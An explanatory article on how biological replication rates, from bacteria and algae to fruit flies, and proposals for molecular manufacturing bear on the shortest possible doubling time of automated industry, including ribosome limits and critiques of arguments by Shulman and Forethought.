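# Biological and molecular-manufacturing replication rates as bounds on machine doubling time

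## What it means for machines to double, and how the time is measured

Doubling time is the time a growing stock takes to become twice as large. Biologists use the measure for bacteria and economists use it for capital. It is also the usual measure for an industry that does not yet exist, in which machines do all the work of making more machines. Very fast growth of physical production under those conditions is called an industrial explosion, and its maximum speed depends on how short the doubling time of machinery can get.

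Living things and present-day industry have very different doubling times. In a rich broth, the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in 9.4 minutes, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reported that the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate the stock doubles in about eight years, some 450,000 times as long as the bacteria take. Yet a bacterial culture and an industrial economy are both physical systems that take in matter and energy and build more of themselves. Why does industry take so much longer, and how much of the gap could better machines close?

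### Replicators, feedstock and closure

A replicator is any system, living or built, that makes working copies of itself from inputs in its surroundings. These inputs, called its feedstock, can range from rock and air to finished motors and chips. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall counts a system as self-replicating even if its materials, energy or control come from elsewhere, provided that it produces every kind of machine it contains.

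*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) reports another proposal, under which a system reproduces itself if the number of copies rises exponentially for as long as building blocks are in excess. Exponential growth is the only kind with a constant doubling time. A pattern that fills (t + 1)² cells of a grid after t steps also grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Building blocks are in excess for a culture in fresh broth, but they may not be for an industry that has to mine its own ore.

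Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicator can supply for itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey, credits a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating lunar factories with dividing parts closure into three questions: whether the system can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. Parts that must come from outside are called "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans need but cannot make. Speed matters most for doubling time. A system that makes 96% of itself in a week but waits a year for the other 4% takes a year to double.

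### The growth rate and the simplest rule for machines

The growth rate, written λ, is the fraction by which a stock grows per unit of time under continuous compounding. A stock that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × e^(λt) after time t. Setting that equal to 2N₀ and solving for t gives the doubling time T:

T = 0.693 / λ

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The bacterium offers a check. Its measured growth rate is 4.43 per hour, and 0.693 divided by 4.43 is 0.156 hours, or 9.4 minutes. Rates that people quote as yearly percentages need a conversion first. A 9% rise over a year corresponds to a λ of 0.086 per year, hence the eight years for robots. At slow rates the difference is trivial, but at fast ones it is not: a λ of 1 per year means a stock 2.7 times as large after a year, not twice as large.

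For machines that make machines, the simplest growth rule is a ratio:

λ = yearly output of capital goods / stock of capital that makes them

A plant worth 2 units that yields 1 unit of new plant a year has a growth rate of 1/2, or 0.5 per year. If each new piece goes to work as soon as it exists and adds its own output to the total, the plant doubles in 0.693/0.5, or 1.39 years. If the new plant stands idle until a complete second copy is ready, doubling takes two years, the time needed to make 2 units at 1 unit a year.

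Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry could grow, takes the two-year route. In its example a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion of value a year doubles in two years. (The summary table in the note prints the ratio upside down, with output over capital labelled as the doubling time. Output over capital is the growth rate. The worked example has it the right way round.)

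Real plant also wears out, takes time to install, and spends part of its effort on things other than more plant. Each of these changes the answer for the same 2-unit plant:

| Assumption | λ per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output becomes new plant, which works at once | 0.50 | 1.39 years |
| A tenth of the stock wears out each year | 0.40 | 1.73 years |
| Only three quarters of output becomes new plant | 0.375 | 1.85 years |
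| New plant starts work a year after it leaves the factory | 0.35 | 1.97 years |
| New plant stays idle until a full copy is ready | 0.35 | 2.00 years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same kind of correction. It imagines automated factories that could double in number in two years if they built nothing but factories. If three quarters of them build factories, the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and takes about two and a half years to double.

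Delay matters more as growth gets faster. In the delay row, a year's wait adds about seven months to the doubling time. For an industry that would otherwise double in a month, the same wait would account for most of the doubling time.

### Copying time, payback time and doubling time

Much confusion comes from treating three quantities as one. Copying time is how long it takes to build one copy of a machine. Payback time is how long a machine takes to recover the money or energy spent on it. Doubling time is how long a whole stock of machines takes to double. The three are equal only in special cases.

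In Hall's model of replicating machines, a machine that takes s elementary operations to build, and has n working units that each perform a operations per second, copies itself in s/(n × a) seconds. Each machine builds one copy at a time and the copy starts work at once, so the population doubles in the same time. If doubling the number of working units in a machine also doubles the number of operations needed to build it, the growth rate does not change. Hall concludes that parallelism alone does not make a replicator population grow faster, but that specialised units, which are simpler and faster, can.

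Bacteria can double in less time than it takes to copy their chromosome. At its fastest, *Escherichia coli* doubles in about 20 minutes, but *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* puts the time to copy its chromosome at about 40 minutes, with division some 20 minutes after that. This is possible because the rounds overlap. A cell starts a new round of copying before the last one has finished, so the chromosome copy that lets a cell divide now was begun in its grandmother. Helmstetter and Cooper proposed this explanation in 1968, as *Novel Principles and Methods in Bacterial Cell Cycle Physiology* recounts. More generally, a cell holds many molecular machines that copy themselves in parallel, and *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) concludes that the doubling time therefore can't be read directly from the time one copy takes.

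For machines, the quoted copying time usually errs in the other direction, because it leaves out some of the work. RepRap is a project to develop 3D printers that print many of their own parts. One estimate on its wiki put the time to print a full set of parts for a small model at about 15 hours. RepRap's *Doubling time* notes that this covers only printing. A generation is complete only when someone has assembled the new printer, calibrated it, loaded it with plastic and started it printing a successor. By that measure, the page estimated that doubling could take a week with the standard design at the time, and a day with an improved small one, given plenty of human helpers.

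Payback time is the most tempting of the three measures because it is so easy to calculate. Forethought assumes a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it pays for itself in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a similar figure, about six months, as the time in which robots could finance a doubling of their own number. Forethought does not, because a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot stock doubles every year, factories must also double every year, and each year's robots have to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them at the normal pace. These two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers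 it to about a year or less to account for savings from cheap AI labour.

Financial payback time can also overstate the doubling time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that outside investment can make robots multiply faster than their own earnings would allow.

Energy limits doubling time more strictly, at least once the new industry has outgrown the old power supply. Energy payback time is how long an energy source takes to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than 1/10 per day, so it cannot double in less than 6.9 days, even if nothing except the panels takes energy to make.

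A stock of machines can double quickly without any of the machines reproducing. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) work with a scenario in which the number of humanoid robots grows from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, with human-run industry building all the robots. That is nearly 17 doublings in 25 years, or one every year and a half. They distinguish this from replicative growth, in which existing robots help to make new ones. Replicative growth sustains itself only if the average robot accounts for more than one new robot before it is scrapped. Robot sales figures do not show whether that condition holds, however fast they rise.

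### Upper bounds, lower bounds and existence proofs

An upper bound on the growth rate λ sets a lower bound on the doubling time T, because T = 0.693/λ. Binder's panels cannot grow faster than 0.1 per day, so they cannot double in under 6.9 days.

Authors state bounds in different forms, so their results can seem to contradict each other. Forethought gives "days or weeks" as an upper bound on how fast robots could come to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse call their robot payback estimate a "soft lower bound", meaning that growth could well be faster than the estimate suggests. The phrase "shortest possible doubling time" avoids this confusion because it has only one meaning.

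Some of the disagreement is real, though. Forethought uses animals to estimate the top speed of machines, while Freitas and Merkle treat organisms as benchmarks for the minimum performance to expect from future replicators. The same flies and bacteria cannot set both the maximum and the minimum speed. Strictly, an organism is an existence proof, meaning it shows that something is physically possible, but not that it can be done in another form. If a fly population doubles in some number of days, the shortest possible doubling time for a fly-like system is no longer than that. This doesn't show whether a steel mill could match the fly, or whether a better design could beat it. An energy balance, by contrast, rules out doubling faster than a certain rate but doesn't show that any system can reach that rate.

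### What has to double

Forethought expects that self-replicating machinery will probably be a whole array of machines, spread over many factories, that can reproduce only collectively, rather than a robot that builds another robot. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that such a system must extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips that run the robots. Something close to this already exists if human workers are counted as part of the system. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who observed that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories, since otherwise there would be none.

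So the stock in question is mines, power supply, factories, chips and robots together. One part can grow faster than the others for a while by using what they have already built. A car plant that switches to making robots, for example, does not need a new mine on the first day. Over many doublings, though, the parts have to grow at the same rate. That rate can be lower than the slowest part could reach alone, because each sector needs the output of the others. In Binder's calculation for an economy on present-day solar power, electricity alone would permit a growth rate of 0.64 per year, but the whole system grows at only 0.48.

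### Four views of the limit

Nobody has built an industry of this kind, so estimates of its shortest possible doubling time depend on what each author uses as a starting point. Forethought starts from animals, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. They argue that fruit flies have brains, muscles and digestion, and their populations can double in days, so machines with comparable abilities might do so too.

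Advocates of molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products with machines that place molecules in chosen positions, expect faster replication than that. Freitas and Merkle describe replicators that would copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds.

A more practical approach estimates how long the output of existing factories would take to replace them if labour were free. The estimate is roughly a year, and the approach then assumes that technology will shorten it.

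Some doubt that the doubling times of living things carry over to machinery. Binder accepts that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but algae cannot generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances, all of which an industrial economy needs.

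## How fast living things double, and what sets the pace

Living things take from ten minutes to a year or more to double. The fastest rates were all measured in laboratories, where researchers choose the food, light and temperature, so a doubling time means little unless the conditions are given.

*Is faster always better?* (Brückner, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) compiled growth rates for the two bacteria in the table below, *Vibrio natriegens* and *Escherichia coli*. *Extending the limits of algal growth and stress resilience* (Geffen, Matityahu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on *Chlorella ohadii*, a green alga from the sand crusts of the Negev desert. The review calls the alga's doubling time yeast-level, and the table's yeast row is based on that comparison. The figure for a related alga, *Chlorella sorokiniana*, comes from *Distinctions in photochemistry between Chlorella ohadii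 and Chlorella sorokiniana*. *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* (Krishnan, Likhogrud and colleagues, 2021) measured the growth of *Picochlorum celeri*, a seawater alga.

The duckweed and fruit fly rows have weaker support because they rest on remarks by the researcher Carl Shulman in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He said that duckweed doubles in a couple of days and that fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a matter of weeks. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so if that took two to four weeks, the flies would double every two to four days.

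| Organism | Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* (bacterium) | Rich broth | 9.4–18 minutes |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | Glucose and salts | 21–25 minutes |
| *Escherichia coli* (bacterium) | Rich broth, fast strains | 21 minutes |
| *Escherichia coli* | Glucose and salts | 55 minutes |
| Yeast | Feeding on sugar | About 1.5–2 hours |
| *Chlorella ohadii* (green alga) | Light and carbon dioxide | 1.5–2.5 hours |
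| *Chlorella sorokiniana* (green alga) | Extreme light, ample carbon dioxide | 1.8 hours |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973 (cyanobacterium) | 41 °C, constant light, 3% carbon dioxide | 1.9 hours |
| *Picochlorum celeri* (green alga) | 33 °C, constant light, seawater salts | 2.2 hours |
| *Synechococcus* PCC 11801 (cyanobacterium) | 41 °C, strong light, ordinary air | 2.3 hours |
| Duckweed (floating plant) | Sunlight | About 2 days |
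| Fruit fly | Not stated | About 2–4 days |

### How fast cyanobacteria double

Cyanobacteria are photosynthetic bacteria that use light to build themselves from water, carbon dioxide and a few salts. This makes them a closer match for an industry that starts from raw materials than a microbe grown in broth is. Shulman said that they can double in as little as 12 hours, while Binder put the fastest at a couple of hours, a difference of about sixfold.

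Measurements support Binder. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports a doubling time of 1.9 hours at 41 °C and 2.3 hours at 38 °C. A common laboratory strain of the same species needed about 4.1 hours under similar conditions. *Genome Features and Biochemical Characteristics* describes a strain from India that doubled in 2.3 hours on ordinary air, so growth this fast does not require high carbon dioxide.

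Shulman's figure of twelve hours is close to a measured doubling time, though for a slower organism. *Toward Sustainability* lists a growth rate of 1.32 per day for *Synechocystis*, the most widely used cyanobacterium, in fairly dim light, which is a doubling time of 12.6 hours. Even this species has doubled in five to six hours in other experiments. Shulman's figure is therefore fair for an ordinary strain in poor light, but about six times too long for the fastest. However, he was describing growth on sunlight, and the record cultures grew under lamps that were always on.

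The record strain comes from a fast-growing cyanobacterium that Kratz and Myers described in 1955. A culture of it in a University of Texas collection later lost its speed and could no longer grow at 38 °C. Researchers recovered the fast form by isolating a single colony that still grew at that temperature.

### The ribosome limit

Ribosomes are the molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins. They make every protein in a cell, including the 50 or so proteins in each ribosome. The time ribosomes take to make their own proteins limits how fast a bacterium can grow.

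A cell can relieve most other bottlenecks by making more of the proteins involved. If it takes in sugar too slowly, for example, it can make more of the proteins that carry sugar inside. Belliveau, Chure and colleagues tested how far this holds in *E. coli* in *Fundamental limits on the rate of bacterial growth* (2021). They combined counts of about 4,000 proteins at 36 growth rates, then estimated how many copies of each main piece of machinery a cell would need to double at those rates. For most processes, the cells had roughly what they needed and little more. Ribosomes were the exception, because each extra ribosome needs its own full set of proteins. Hall's machines have the same problem when extra working units add to the work of copying.

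The proteins of one ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, and the fastest ribosomes measured in *E. coli* add about 17 a second. One ribosome therefore needs at least 441 seconds, or a little over seven minutes, to make the proteins for another.

A large population of ribosomes could double sooner than that, because many ribosomes work on the next sets at once and each new ribosome adds to the output as soon as it is complete. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.693 × 441 seconds, or about five minutes. *A Minimalistic Resource Allocation Model to Explain Ubiquitous Increase in Protein Expression* points out the factor of 0.693, but many published limits omit it. For example, *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* gives six minutes, assuming a slightly smaller ribosome working at 21 amino acids a second.

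No real cell consists only of ribosomes. Suppose that a cell's proteins contain N amino acids in total, and that its R ribosomes each add r amino acids a second. The cell then gains R × r amino acids a second, so its growth rate is R × r / N. If each ribosome contains L amino acids, the ribosomal share of the cell's protein, written Φ, is R × L / N. Putting the two together gives:

λ = (r / L) × Φ × f

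where f is the fraction of ribosomes that are at work. The first term is the ribosome's own copying speed, and the other two can only reduce it.

The formula's results are close to measured doubling times. *Transcription-translation machinery* (2021) cites a ribosomal share of 30% in *E. coli* that doubles every 20 minutes. The formula gives 17 minutes for that share if every ribosome is active. Idle or unfinished ribosomes could explain the 3-minute difference.

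*Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018) estimates from a model that a new ribosome takes about six minutes to assemble, three times the usual estimate, in a cell that doubles every 21 minutes. Assembly adds less than six minutes to the doubling time because existing ribosomes start making the next batch of proteins while the last batch is still assembling into ribosomes.

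To double in 9.4 minutes with ribosomes like those of *E. coli*, *V. natriegens* would need 54% of its protein to be ribosomal, according to the formula. Alternatively, its ribosomes could work faster. Brückner and colleagues report 115,000 ribosomes per *V. natriegens* cell at a growth rate of 4 per hour, compared with 70,000 for *E. coli* at 2 per hour.

RNA, which makes up about two thirds of a ribosome's mass, may be part of the answer. *E. coli* has seven sets of genes for ribosomal RNA, and each can supply enough RNA for about one ribosome a second. *V. natriegens* has at least 13 sets. Belliveau and colleagues conclude that this supply starts to limit *E. coli* at its fastest growth rates. Overlapping rounds of chromosome copying increase the supply by giving a fast-growing cell extra copies of the genes. If about 70 minutes pass between the start of a round and cell division, a cell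 that doubles every 21 minutes has on average about ten copies (2^(70/21)) of the region where most of these genes sit.

*V. natriegens* also splits its DNA between two chromosomes, which it can copy at the same time. Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens*, fused the two into one and the bacterium still grew rapidly, so its speed does not require two chromosomes. *Genome concentration limits cell growth and modulates proteome composition in Escherichia coli* argues that a cell with too little DNA for its volume grows more slowly. The ribosome limit therefore sets a minimum doubling time, but other limits can keep a cell from reaching it.

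### Why cells grow more slowly on simpler food

Rich broth contains amino acids and many other ready-made ingredients. A cell growing on glucose and salts has to make them itself, so its ribosomes must first make the necessary enzymes. This lengthens the doubling time of *E. coli* from 21 minutes to 55, and that of *V. natriegens* by a similar factor, from 9.4 minutes to 21 at best.

In *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023) calculated what accounts for the extra time. They started with a model cell made only of ribosomal proteins and added the other systems step by step.

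| Contents of the model cell | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal proteins, with amino acids supplied | 6 minutes |
| The same, plus enzymes that make amino acids | 16 minutes |
| The same, plus RNA and the means to make it | 19 minutes |
| Simplified whole cell on glucose and salts | 41 minutes |
| Simplified whole cell on rich medium | 16 minutes |

The second row shows where the added time comes from. An enzyme is a chain of amino acids, so it has to process as many amino acids as it contains to make up for those used to build it. In the model this takes about three seconds per enzyme. A sequence of 200 reactions needs 200 kinds of enzyme, which together add ten minutes.

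For most components, the doubling time in these models depends on how many different kinds of part a cell must make, not on the total number of parts. Needing more kinds of enzyme lengthens the doubling time, but having ten times as many ribosomes, and ten times as much of everything that supports them, does not.

The model's whole-cell doubling times are somewhat shorter than those of real *E. coli*, which doubles in 21 minutes on rich medium and 55 on glucose. This is expected, because the model leaves out every protein that does not directly serve growth. It reproduces the size of the slowdown from rich medium to glucose fairly well.

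Small changes to the food can matter too. *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering* gives a doubling time of 15 minutes for *V. natriegens* in a brain-and-heart broth with three added salts, and 9.8 minutes in the same broth with sea salt. But the gains shrink as the food improves, because once one nutrient is plentiful, something else limits growth. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2025), in *Global constraint principle for microbial growth laws*, proved that this pattern follows from the way any cell must divide limited resources among its processes.

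At the other extreme, a cell on very poor food does not use all its ribosomes. Belliveau and colleagues report that nearly all ribosomes are active when *E. coli* grows faster than about 0.75 per hour, a doubling time of 55 minutes. Below that rate, the active fraction drops sharply. The idle ribosomes may let the cell grow faster soon after food returns.

Cyanobacteria and algae are more self-sufficient than bacteria grown on glucose because they make their own sugar from carbon dioxide. The fastest of them double in about two hours, compared with 21 to 25 minutes for *V. natriegens* on glucose. Growth therefore tends to slow as closure rises, but yeast that feeds on sugar is no faster than *C. ohadii*, which makes its own. Even the most self-sufficient of these cells doubles in hours. Making nearly everything from simple inputs slows a cell's doubling by a factor of perhaps ten or fifteen.

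### Why larger organisms double more slowly

Larger organisms usually take longer to double. Ecologists often describe the trend with a quarter-power law, in which the maximum growth rate falls with the fourth root of body mass M:

λ ∝ M^(−1/4)

An organism 10,000 times heavier than another should therefore take about ten times as long to double. *E. coli* weighs around a trillionth of a gram and doubles in 21 minutes at best. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, a billion times as much, so it should take 178 times as long, or 2.6 days. This falls within the range that Shulman's remark implies. For a 300-gram rat the law gives about two months, and for a one-tonne tree about 15 months. These are only rough guides, since a tree that needs decades to bear seed will double far more slowly than its weight suggests.

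One cause of the trend is geometry. *E. coli* makes most of its energy at its inner membrane, which lies just beneath the cell's surface. If the cell becomes twice as long, wide and deep, it has eight times the volume to supply but only four times the membrane. The size at which this limits growth is less clear. In the model by Abner and colleagues, a cell doubling as fast as possible on rich medium runs out of membrane at about 25,000 ribosomes. Real *E. coli* has 70,000 at its fastest growth, so the model's limit is too low. Belliveau and colleagues find that a membrane packed with energy-making proteins could supply about ten times what *E. coli* needs at the growth rates they studied. Larger cells, such as those of animals and plants, avoid this limit with folded membranes inside the cell.

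For animals, the time it takes to grow up matters more. If each female leaves n surviving daughters, and a generation lasts G days, the growth rate is roughly:

λ = ln(n) / G

If each fly leaves 100 surviving daughters and a generation takes two weeks, the population doubles every 2.1 days. Raising the number of daughters to 200 shortens the doubling time only to 1.8 days, whereas keeping it at 100 and cutting the generation to one week shortens it to just over one day. The growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of surviving daughters, so a large animal cannot easily make up for maturing slowly by having more young.

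Small size makes fast growth possible but does not ensure it, and the size trend has many exceptions. Within *E. coli* the trend is reversed, since cells on better food are larger and also grow faster. Temperature can also outweigh the effect of size. Krishnan and colleagues found that *P. celeri* doubled in about 2.5 hours at 35 °C, but in 14 hours at 45 °C and roughly two weeks at 4 °C.

### Peak rates, crowding and growth outdoors

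The record rates do not last long. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* notes that reports of *V. natriegens* doubling in under ten minutes cover only short periods of growth. Eventually a culture uses up its food or oxygen, or the cells begin to block one another's light.

The densest cultures of *V. natriegens* have reached 60 grams of dry cells per litre. If a bacterium has a dry mass of about 0.3 trillionths of a gram, a single cell in a litre of medium would reach that density after 47 or 48 doublings. At the growth rate on glucose and salts, this would take 17 to 20 hours. In practice, cultures start with far more than one cell. A culture that starts at 0.06 grams per litre can double only about ten times before it reaches 60 grams per litre.

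Algae become crowded much earlier, because they shade each other. *Processes independent of nonphotochemical quenching protect a high-light-tolerant desert alga* describes diluting *C. ohadii* fourfold every eight hours to prevent this. That left room for just two doublings between dilutions, so the alga was taking at least four hours to double in those flasks, much longer than its record time.

The conditions that give the fastest growth may not produce the most biomass. The cyanobacterium from India grew fastest on ordinary air, but with 1% carbon dioxide it grew steadily for longer and ended with more biomass. The ranking of strains also changes with conditions. *Development of a Biotechnology Platform for the Fast-Growing Cyanobacterium* reports that another *Synechococcus* strain outgrew the record holder at 30 °C, in weaker light than the record holder grows best in. Under the record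 holder's preferred conditions, both strains grew fast for the first 24 hours.

Krishnan and colleagues grew *P. celeri* for months in three outdoor ponds in Arizona, each 20 centimetres deep and holding 820 litres. Every Monday, Wednesday and Friday they removed part of the culture and replaced it with fresh medium. From June to September 2020 the share removed averaged 80%. To recover from such a loss, the alga has to multiply fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings. Three recoveries a week make about seven doublings, or one a day.

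An alga that doubles in about two hours in the laboratory took about 24 hours in a pond, where nights, cool mornings and shading slowed it down. It kept up this pace for 111 days, or about 110 doublings, without a collapse, but only because people kept removing most of it. As a result, the amount of algae in the ponds hardly grew.

Crops double more slowly than the ponds did, even when they produce as much dry matter a day. The ponds yielded about 31 grams per square metre a day. Krishnan and colleagues cite 32 grams for corn and 17 to 20 for sugarcane at the height of the season. But the ponds held only about 90 grams per square metre just before each harvest, whereas a cornfield can hold a kilogram or more. At 32 grams a day, a field with one kilogram per square metre takes a month to double. Once the leaves cover the ground, the daily gain stops rising, so each further doubling takes longer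 than the last.

Growth can be even slower in the wild. Belliveau and colleagues cite microbes that may take a year to double, about 25,000 times as long as *E. coli* takes in rich broth.

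## The view that life proves doubling in days is possible

Some researchers cite living things as evidence that an industry of machines could double within weeks or days. Carl Shulman has made this case in two long interviews. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that biology shows systems can reproduce "at least this fast". In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used the idea to estimate that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

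In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman cites cyanobacteria and duckweed, which run on sunlight, and fruit flies, whose bodies he compares to small robots with small computers inside. A stock of machines that doubled at such rates for a year would run short of sunlight, land or metals.

He expects machines to double within months mainly because of how quickly chips and robots could earn back what they cost. He uses organisms such as flies only to show that further progress is physically possible. For example, he thinks the energy payback time of solar panels could fall from about eight months at best today to around one month, and he cites biology as evidence that physics allows it.

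### The argument step by step

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some organisms double in hours or days. (Observed.)
2. They include animals with muscles, senses and brains. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. (Observed, but only in good conditions.)
3. Organisms obey the same physical laws as machines, so physics allows bodies and brains to double that fast. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
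4. Machines that can rebuild a whole industrial economy need not be much slower than these animals. (Assumed.)
5. Engineers or AI systems can find a design for such machines before growth runs out of energy or materials. (Assumed.)
6. Therefore an industry of machines could come to double in days or weeks.

Nearly all the disagreement is about premises 4 and 5, but the numbers in premise 2 are also worth checking. Forethought calculates the fly figure from breeding data. At 29 °C a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies can therefore become 202 in eight days, a doubling every 1.2 days. This assumes that every egg survives. If only one egg in ten survived and the females kept laying for the rest of their 40-day lives, the population would still double about every two days.

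The rat figure comes from an Indian school textbook and is a little shorter than the two months the quarter-power law gives for an animal of that size.

### Why the argument uses animals with brains

A bacterium doubles far faster than a fly, but Davidson and Hadshar leave bacteria out because they doubt that anything so simple could do what a useful replicator must: at some point, stop copying itself and start building the machines that build everything else. A replicator might make this switch by instinct or on instructions from an AI. Davidson and Hadshar therefore look for the fastest-doubling creatures with brains.

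But if AI systems elsewhere do the thinking, the replicator only has to receive and follow instructions, which may not require a brain. Biologists already use chemicals and light to switch genes on and off in bacteria. The more serious problem is that neither bacteria nor fruit flies can dig ore or put up a building.

The fly's brain is also a weaker example than it first seems, because it shows how fast a nervous system can double, not how fast a programmable computer can. *Fruit Fly Connectome Completed* (2024) reports that the brain has 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A fly builds all of this in a week, but nobody can load software into it. Forethought concedes this in a footnote, and Shulman raised the same difficulty with Patel. Brains grow by cell division and form partly random connections, so no two are alike, whereas chips of one design are similar enough to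 run the same file. Shulman concluded that a computer grown like a brain would be worth less than a chip if existing AI systems could not be copied into it.

If the requirement that an animal be clever enough to rebuild the economy were applied strictly, it would also exclude rats, because only humans have built an industrial economy. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, put the fastest human population growth at about 4% a year, a doubling time of about 18 years.

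| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Source of energy | Handles objects | Has built an industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | About 2 hours | Sunlight | No | No |
| Duckweed | About 1.3–4.5 days | Sunlight | No | No |
| Fruit fly | About 1–4 days | Food | Barely | No |
| Rat | About 6 weeks | Food | Yes | No |
| Human | About 18 years | Food | Yes | Yes |

(The duckweed range comes from measurements that a reader cited in the comments on Forethought's note.)

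No organism in the table has everything an industry needs. Shulman cites the plants and microbes for solar power and the flies for bodies and brains, then concludes that systems with bodies and computers can double very quickly. This does not strictly follow, because two things that are possible separately may not be possible together.

The energy gap is easy to close. Algae that double every day could feed flies that double every two days. If flies turn a tenth of their food into body mass, each kilogram of flies would need about ten kilograms of algae, and the two stocks could grow together at the flies' pace. This ignores the ponds and pumps, which would also have to double. The last column of the table is a harder problem. Nothing that doubles in days has ever made steel or a computer chip, so premise 4 rests on an expectation about machines rather than on evidence from any animal.

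### Whether complicated things have to double slowly

Wiblin raised this worry with Shulman, asking whether an economy that makes computer chips might need years to double rather than months. He reasoned that doubling time rises from microbes to insects to mammals, and that such an economy is more complicated than any mammal.

Shulman accepted that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food. A wild chicken spends most of the energy it finds on looking for more food, so it has little left for growth. Breeders have produced chickens that, given unlimited feed, grow far larger than wild adults in six weeks. For humans, he also cited the years each child spends learning. An AI system needs to learn only once, and its operators can then copy it onto every new machine.

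The point about learning is strong because it removes the main reason to use the 18-year human figure, since most of that time goes into raising people who can work. The chicken example is less convincing. A chick that grows from 40 grams to 2.5 kilograms in six weeks doubles its mass about once a week, but the flock has not doubled, because the bird still has to mature, lay eggs and hatch them. The chick's growth shows that large animals can add tissue quickly when food is plentiful, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they can reproduce.

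One reader of Forethought's note suggested avoiding the problem of size by multiplying small creatures and then merging them into large ones. Insects already rebuild their bodies when they change from larva to adult. Suppose that AI systems designed something like a fruit fly that could combine with others of its kind into a 100-kilogram "biorobot". If 1,000 of these flies, weighing a milligram each, doubled in number every two days, then after 50 doublings, or 100 days, they would have enough mass for 10 billion such robots.

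The arithmetic is right, but the last doubling would add 500 million tonnes of flies in two days, and flies need to eat more than the weight they gain. The world harvests around 3 billion tonnes of grain a year, or about 16 million tonnes every two days, so the flies would run out of food well before then. One of the note's authors had other doubts, because he knew of no case in which metamorphosis merges millions of animals into one and did not see how the flies would adapt their work to an economy's needs. Another reader thought that designing such a creature would take a superhuman understanding of biology, and that by then the question would hardly matter.

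### Whether engineers could beat evolution

The arguments so far treat animal replication rates as a speed that machines might struggle to reach, but others think machines could exceed it. When Forethought called "days or weeks" an upper bound, a reader objected that this was like using a cheetah's top speed as the limit for a robot's. Evolution didn't necessarily produce the fastest possible design, so a good machine designer should be able to do better.

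One of the note's authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. He now saw the figure as an estimate that could be wrong in either direction. Machines could double faster than flies if engineers outdo evolution, or more slowly if flies lack abilities that a whole economy needs.

There are good reasons to think that evolution misses designs. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of two genes, A and B, where B helps only animals that carry A. Suppose B gives those animals a 5% advantage, but only 1% of the population has A. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and a new copy has about one chance in a thousand of spreading to the whole population. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common, which may take a thousand generations. A mechanism with many interdependent parts can take evolution millions of years, whereas an engineer can design all the parts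 together.

That argument is weaker for fast microbes. A thousand generations of *E. coli* take only about two weeks in rich broth, and a gene that speeds up growth on its own needs no partner. Bacteria more likely fall short of their fastest possible growth because natural selection favors survival, which depends only partly on growing fast. Wild bacteria carry proteins to deal with hunger, poisons and viruses. Judging by the model cell of Abner and colleagues, which lacks such proteins, removing them might shorten the doubling time on rich medium by about a quarter.

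Some parts of a cell leave even less room for improvement. Triose phosphate isomerase, an enzyme that helps to break down sugar, converts its target molecules about as fast as random motion brings them to it, so no redesign could make it much faster at the same concentrations. The rotating enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, wastes very little of the energy that drives it. In photosynthesis, most photons that reach the reaction centres move an electron. The last two examples concern efficiency rather than speed, but they show that evolution sometimes gets very close to what physics permits.

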